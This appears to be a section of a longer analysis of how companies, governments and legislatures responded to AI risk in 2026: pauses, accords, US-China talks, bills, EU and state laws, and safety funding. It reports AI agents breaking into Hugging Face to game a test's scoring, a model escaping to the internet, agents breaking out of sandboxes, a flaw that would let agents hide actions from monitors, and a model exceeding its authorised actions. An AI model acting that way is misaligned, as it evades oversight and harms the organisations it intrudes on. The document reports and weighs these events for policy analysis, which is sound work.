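If Thomas is right, the earlier calculation about nuclear war needs no special correction for survivorship. Humanity's survival for about 200,000 years is also strong evidence that natural causes of extinction are rare. Surviving that long is roughly a million times more likely if the annual risk is 1 in 100 million than if it is about 1 in 14,000. But no AI more capable than people existed during those years, so this record does not show that humanity would survive one.

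## The response to AI risk up to December 2026

The response to AI risk so far is more direct evidence about r, the chance of an adequate response, than any historical case, because it involves the companies, governments and technology that will matter later. But it covers a short time, because although people have warned about AI for decades, most of the response came in the five months after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

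### The Hugging Face break-in as a warning shot

The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July. METR investigated and found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity test took part, apparently to learn how the test was scored.

Many people who expect a strong response think an incident like this will trigger it. OpenAI responded on 18 August, about five weeks after the break-in, by announcing a two-week pause in part of its training. It also shifted resources towards safety, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026).

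The new defences soon failed when one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet in September. The company stopped training its most capable models and resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their closed environments. Some of them reached the live internet through previously unknown software flaws, which OpenAI fixed before it restarted training.

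The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. It also reports that METR and the safety group Redwood Research, in a pilot review earlier in the year, found a weakness that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has repaired the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers have not checked the repairs.

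The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI was also shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

| Company | What it held back | When | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | part of the training of its latest models | two weeks, announced on 18 August | its largest planned training run began again on 28 August |
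| OpenAI | training of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | resumed after repairs |
| OpenAI | public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | planned for October | shelved |
| Anthropic | the first stage of training its next model | at least six weeks from November | due to begin in January |

The July break-in therefore led to action within weeks. Most of it was security work, which makes it harder for agents to escape but does not make them less inclined to try. The company that acted had also caused the incident and faced the most embarrassment, so a better test of the warning-shot theory is whether anyone else changed course.

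### Pledges to slow down

On 12 September Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the speed of development, and cooperation between countries. Within nine hours the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Anthropic promised to admit outside evaluators whatever its rivals did, and OpenAI promised to do the same.

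The essay came four days after Coxon's resignation and two months after the break-in, so nobody can say how much either event contributed to it. Endorsing a slower pace requires no sacrifice, so what the companies gave up afterwards is better evidence than the endorsement.

On 30 November, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the expensive first stage, in which a model learns its basic abilities. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026) gives safety and security concerns as the reason. In a passage reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that six weeks is a lot in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

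Anthropic is also moving engineers from work on new abilities to safety, security and monitoring. Dozens have already moved and more than 100 others are following, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The company is continuing smaller research projects, which will make up for part of the delay. It says it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its security by January.

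A second measure targets recursive self-improvement. After training a model more advanced than any before it, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* Two weeks is very short for studying a new kind of system, and Anthropic itself calls the rule experimental. But the rule limits the process that many researchers fear most, and few had expected a leading company to adopt such a limit without a legal duty.

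OpenAI's leaders published their own essay the same day. They proposed limiting how far superintelligent systems may exceed human intelligence and adding new safeguards before each further step. They also proposed common standards so that careful companies do not lose out to hasty ones. They did not announce a new pause.

Anthropic had moved in the opposite direction in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when it will hold back a model. The old version committed the company to pausing if its safeguards were inadequate, whatever its competitors did. Under the new version, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over them. Nine months later it delayed a model even though, by Amodei's account, its rivals were close behind. The written policy was therefore a poor guide to what the company would do, and its recent promises may be no better.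 Amodei accepts that voluntary measures are not enough and says only a law can make every company comply.

### The White House accord and the talks with China

The Trump administration had begun to take notice of AI risk before the break-in. On 2 June Trump signed an order that lets developers give the government early access to certain advanced models. Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026) notes that the final text cut the access period to 30 days, from 90 in earlier drafts, and expressly rejected compulsory licences. Even so, Mondaq calls the order a notable departure for an administration that had revoked President Biden's AI order on its first day.

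On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord on "super intelligence" that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles' *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (2026). Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI. Five days later he announced a "Super Intelligence Force", which CBS News linked to his meeting with the company heads.

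The accord had no dates for its main commitments until the signatories met officials on 3 December. The companies then agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim to" have an independent committee of each board review compliance by the January date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Companies face no penalty for missing these dates. One of the controls is meant to stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways, as happened in July.

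In late September, the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue's aims included sharing ways to test advanced models and setting up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*).

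According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said the two leaders agreed at the summit that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. China's state news agency said Xi wanted the countries to work together so that AI "remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The same article explains that Trump and his officials use "superintelligence" to mean AI in general, so the dialogue's name does not show that the two governments are discussing what researchers mean by the term.

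A promise about military decisions could make an accidental war less likely. It would not help if a company lost control of a model in its own laboratory, and neither side has said how the other could verify its compliance. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough at the summit, held days after Washington tightened limits on China's access to AI chips. Still, the two countries that matter most started talking about the danger within months of the danger becoming obvious.

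### Bills in Congress

Congress has passed no law on the safety of the most advanced models, though it was already working on one before July. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft in early June and then a fuller bill, the FRONTIER Act. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, is dated 21 July, only ten days after the break-in began, so they had probably settled most of the text before the break-in.

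According to the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*, the bill would create a public register of frontier developers and require them to report serious incidents within 72 hours, down from 15 days in the June draft. Developers would have to report some incidents even if nobody was harmed, including a loss of control, the theft of a model, and a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls. The government could issue emergency orders only if a catastrophe was under way or impending.

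One definition in the bill could weaken it considerably. Under it, a developer would have reduced a model's catastrophic risk enough if the expected benefits outweighed the remaining risk. A company that expects its AI to cure most diseases could therefore accept a very large risk, and most company heads expect benefits on that scale.

By 17 September, eleven AI bills had passed committee, but none had reached the floor of the House of Representatives (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were asking for a vote on their own bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Everett and Gold thought Congress had almost lost its chance to act before the November elections (2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*). By 29 September, wider talks between the parties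 had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

#### The November elections

Democrats won both chambers on 3 November. In an exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The question combined the two subjects, but local votes held the same day suggest that data centres mattered a lot. About 45 communities voted on data-centre measures, and the main complaints were electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure (Landes, *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*). Legislators may therefore be right if they read the exit poll as a demand for lower electricity bills.

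The new Congress meets in January 2027 with many proposals to choose from.

| Proposal | Main demand | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | register, outside assessment, reports within 72 hours | Trahan is rewriting it; Obernolte has not agreed to the changes |
| Sanders and Casar bills | pause on large training runs, permanent ban on superintelligence | in committee |
| Cantwell framework | enforceable standards and audits before release | statement of principles |
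| CLAIM Act | developers liable for harm their systems cause | discussion draft |
| Anthropic's bill | tests, public reports, court-ordered halts | private draft |

The most restrictive bills, by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban using more than 10^25 operations to train an AI system until a federal review process exists, with up to 20 years in prison for violations. OpenAI probably used about twice that many to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023, so the pause would apply to every leading developer.

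Anthropic's own draft is much milder. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the government could block a model only by persuading a federal judge that the model might soon cause over $1 billion in damage, or kill or badly hurt more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from the developer's control. Nothing AI companies have disclosed so far has done that much harm. A judge might have found such a risk after the July break-in, but only if officials had learned of it in time and had been able to prove what the agents might have done next. The draft would also override some state laws.

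A majority is not enough to pass any of these proposals. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, put the Democrats' majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. Most Senate bills need 60 votes, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, including about 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives. According to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*, many proposals may therefore fail before the 2028 election, partly because Democrats disagree with each other about licences, liability and taxes.

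Some Republicans do want to act. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee until January, hopes the parties will find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. A new House caucus on AI safety has members from both parties, and Omni's *Förnyad vilja att enas om AI-reglering i USA* describes growing support on both sides for regulation, including a ban on AI systems that improve themselves without human involvement.

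Congress had already taken an interest in AI in 2023, when Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine closed meetings on it with technology executives and others. The meetings led to a report that recommended at least $32 billion in federal spending, but many bills then stalled. Hickok and Rotenberg, in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (2026), partly blame the secrecy, because the public never heard why laws were necessary. Schumer blamed Republicans. Two weeks before Senate Democrats re-elected Schumer as their leader on 1 December, Hickenlooper (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to him that the Senate "is acting too slowly". Hickenlooper wants Congress to set up a committee on AI and to consider banning recursive self-improvement.

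### Rules that companies must obey

The European Union has the strictest rules in force. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful models have had to assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to order them to restrict or withdraw a model.

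European governments also delayed part of the law. Its duties for "high-risk" uses, such as AI that selects job applicants, were due to start in August 2026 but will now start on 2 December 2027 for some uses and on 2 August 2028 for others. The rules on the most powerful models were not delayed, so the change matters less for extinction risk than it seems to, although people sometimes cite it as a retreat from AI safety.

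American states have acted while Congress has not.

| Measure | Binding? | Date | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules on the most powerful models | yes | duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | risk assessment and reduction, incident reports |
| California's frontier AI law | yes | 1 January 2026 | published safety plans, incident reports |
| Illinois law on AI in employment | yes | 1 January 2026 | no discrimination by AI in hiring and similar decisions |
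| New York's RAISE Act | yes | 1 January 2027 | published safety plans, incident reports within 72 hours |
| US order on early access to models | no | 2 June 2026 | nothing; developers may take part |
| White House accord | no | first deadline on 31 December 2026 | nothing enforceable |
| US–China dialogue | no | agreed in September 2026 | nothing enforceable |

The Illinois law deals with a different danger and would do nothing about a loss of control. California and New York mainly require companies to say what they are doing. The penalty for a first violation is at most $1 million in either state, which is small compared with the $81.3 billion Anthropic raised when it listed its shares on 19 November. These laws work mostly by giving officials and the public information they could use to demand more of companies.

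States may go further. Democrats took full control of six more states in November, and Congress is now much less likely to override state laws. The federal government also has some strong powers that it rarely uses on American companies, as the June order against two of Anthropic's models showed. In November it used its power over exports to limit Chinese developers' ability to rent advanced chips abroad, and Congress may also ban selling those chips to China. Such limits could preserve American companies' lead and so give them more room to slow down, but they could also make China less willing to agree to anything.

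None of the binding measures limits how capable a model may become or how quickly a company may develop it. The closest is the European Commission's power to withdraw a model from the EU market, which would not stop anyone from training it or using it elsewhere.

### People and money

No one publishes a full account of what the world spends on AI safety, so the available figures are partial. Stephen McAleese listed organisations in the field and estimated how many full-time staff each had. His estimate for 2025 was about 600 people in technical research and 500 in other work, such as policy. His total for 2022 was about 400. He could easily have missed university researchers and company staff whose job titles do not mention safety.

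Anthropic's transfer of more than 100 people in a few months is equivalent to at least a sixth of McAleese's count of technical researchers worldwide, although some of those transferred are going into security and would not have been counted. Money and talent moved to vaccines just as quickly in 2020.

Publicly announced funding for AI safety is small. Britain gave the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute £100 million in 2023, and the US Congress allotted up to $10 million to its American counterpart in 2024. Open Philanthropy, the field's largest charitable funder, offered about $40 million for technical research in early 2025. Together, these budgets and offers come to about $175 million over several years, though actual spending may differ.

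For comparison, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta reported about $410 billion of capital spending in 2025. Much of that went on data centres for AI, but the figure also includes warehouses and ordinary cloud computing, and it excludes researchers' salaries and all spending by other companies. The $175 million omits AI companies' own spending on safety, which they do not disclose. Even if the true total for safety were twenty times as large, it would be less than 1% of the $410 billion.

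A ratio like this shows what the priorities are. The year 2000 problem could not have killed everyone, yet Americans spent about $100 billion on it, hundreds of times as much as all these public and charitable sums. The ratio does not show how much safety spending would be enough, because safety researchers need fewer data centres than the people who train models, and money cannot guarantee new ideas.

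AI companies have not always provided the resources they promised for safety research. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it then had to a team researching how to control superintelligence. It disbanded the team the next year, and people familiar with the work told Fortune that the team had never received its full share.

### The six historical questions

AI can now go through the same questions as the eight earlier risks.

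| Question | Answer for AI | Closest earlier case |
|---|---|---|
| Lead time | 2 to 65 years to a binding duty; no binding limit yet | the year 2000 problem, where it also depends on the first warning |
| Visible harm first? | yes, but limited | recombinant DNA, if an early experiment had gone wrong |
| Cost and payer | potentially enormous; developers, investors and users | climate change |
| Substitute | partly: existing and more specialised AI | ozone, before industry had replacements for every use |
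| Could rivals gain? | yes, greatly | nuclear weapons |
| Bad outcome without action? | disputed | the year 2000 problem |

The lead time between warning and action depends on which warning counts as the first credible one. The mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote in 1960 that people had better be sure a machine's purpose is the one they really want, and Europe's duties for powerful AI models began 65 years later. Counted from the 2023 joint statement on extinction risk, which hundreds of researchers and company heads signed, the lead time is two years. That would be among the shortest on record, but a duty to assess a risk is a much weaker action than the ban on CFCs in spray cans.

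The cost is the hardest part of the comparison to judge. A six-week delay costs society little, while a long halt could wipe out much of the value of companies on which many people's savings depend. Trump regards AI as an engine for the stock market, according to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*. Continuing to use today's models would lower the cost, since they already do much of what customers want, but it would not satisfy a government that wants a military advantage or a company whose investors are paying for superintelligence.

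AI is close to the worst case on rivalry, which separated the successes from the failures better than most of the questions. Its biggest advantage is that the harm so far has been visible and alarming but small. Governments acted on nuclear weapons and leaded petrol only after these had killed people.

### Evidence for and against a strong response

Those who expected a strong response can point to how fast and widely it spread. Within four months of the break-in, OpenAI had paused twice, companies had accepted the idea of outside evaluators, the American and Chinese leaders had discussed human control of AI, and the subject had influenced an election. Anthropic then delayed a model although no accident had forced it to. Forecasters who extended the trend of the previous three years would have predicted none of this. Schubert calls this error sleepwalk bias.

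Those who expected a weak response can reply that binding limits were slower to come than attention. OpenAI's longest announced pause lasted two weeks. The accord has no penalties, the dialogue has no agreed rules, and none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen told the New York Times that the Senate moves like a glacier compared with the torrent of risks from AI. A company that refused to slow down would have faced almost no legal obstacles in the United States.

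The lack of a federal law is weaker evidence for pessimism than it looks, because even hopeful observers should not have expected one so soon. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone thinks a hopeful and a gloomy view equally likely. On the hopeful view, there was a 60% chance that leading developers would pause after an incident like the one in July, compared with 20% on the gloomy view. The pauses then favour the hopeful view by three to one. The chance of a federal law by December was only 10% on the hopeful view and 2% on the gloomy one. The absence of a law therefore lowers the ratio only slightly, to about 2.8 to one, and the person's confidence in the hopeful view rises from 50% to about 73%.

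Much depends on the first pair of numbers. A pessimist could say that he always expected short pauses that required little sacrifice, in which case they are no evidence against him. A longer record would be harder to dismiss. If Anthropic extends its delay in January and loses customers to a rival, that will be stronger evidence than the first six weeks. If Congress still has no law by the end of 2027, after an election in which more than half of voters named AI and data centres as important, the hopeful view will be much harder to defend.

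Both sides can also mistake evidence about effort for evidence about success. Pauses, accords and committees show whether people will try to reduce the risk, but reveal little about whether anyone can make a superintelligent system safe. According to Hubinger, Anthropic had no plan for doing so in September.
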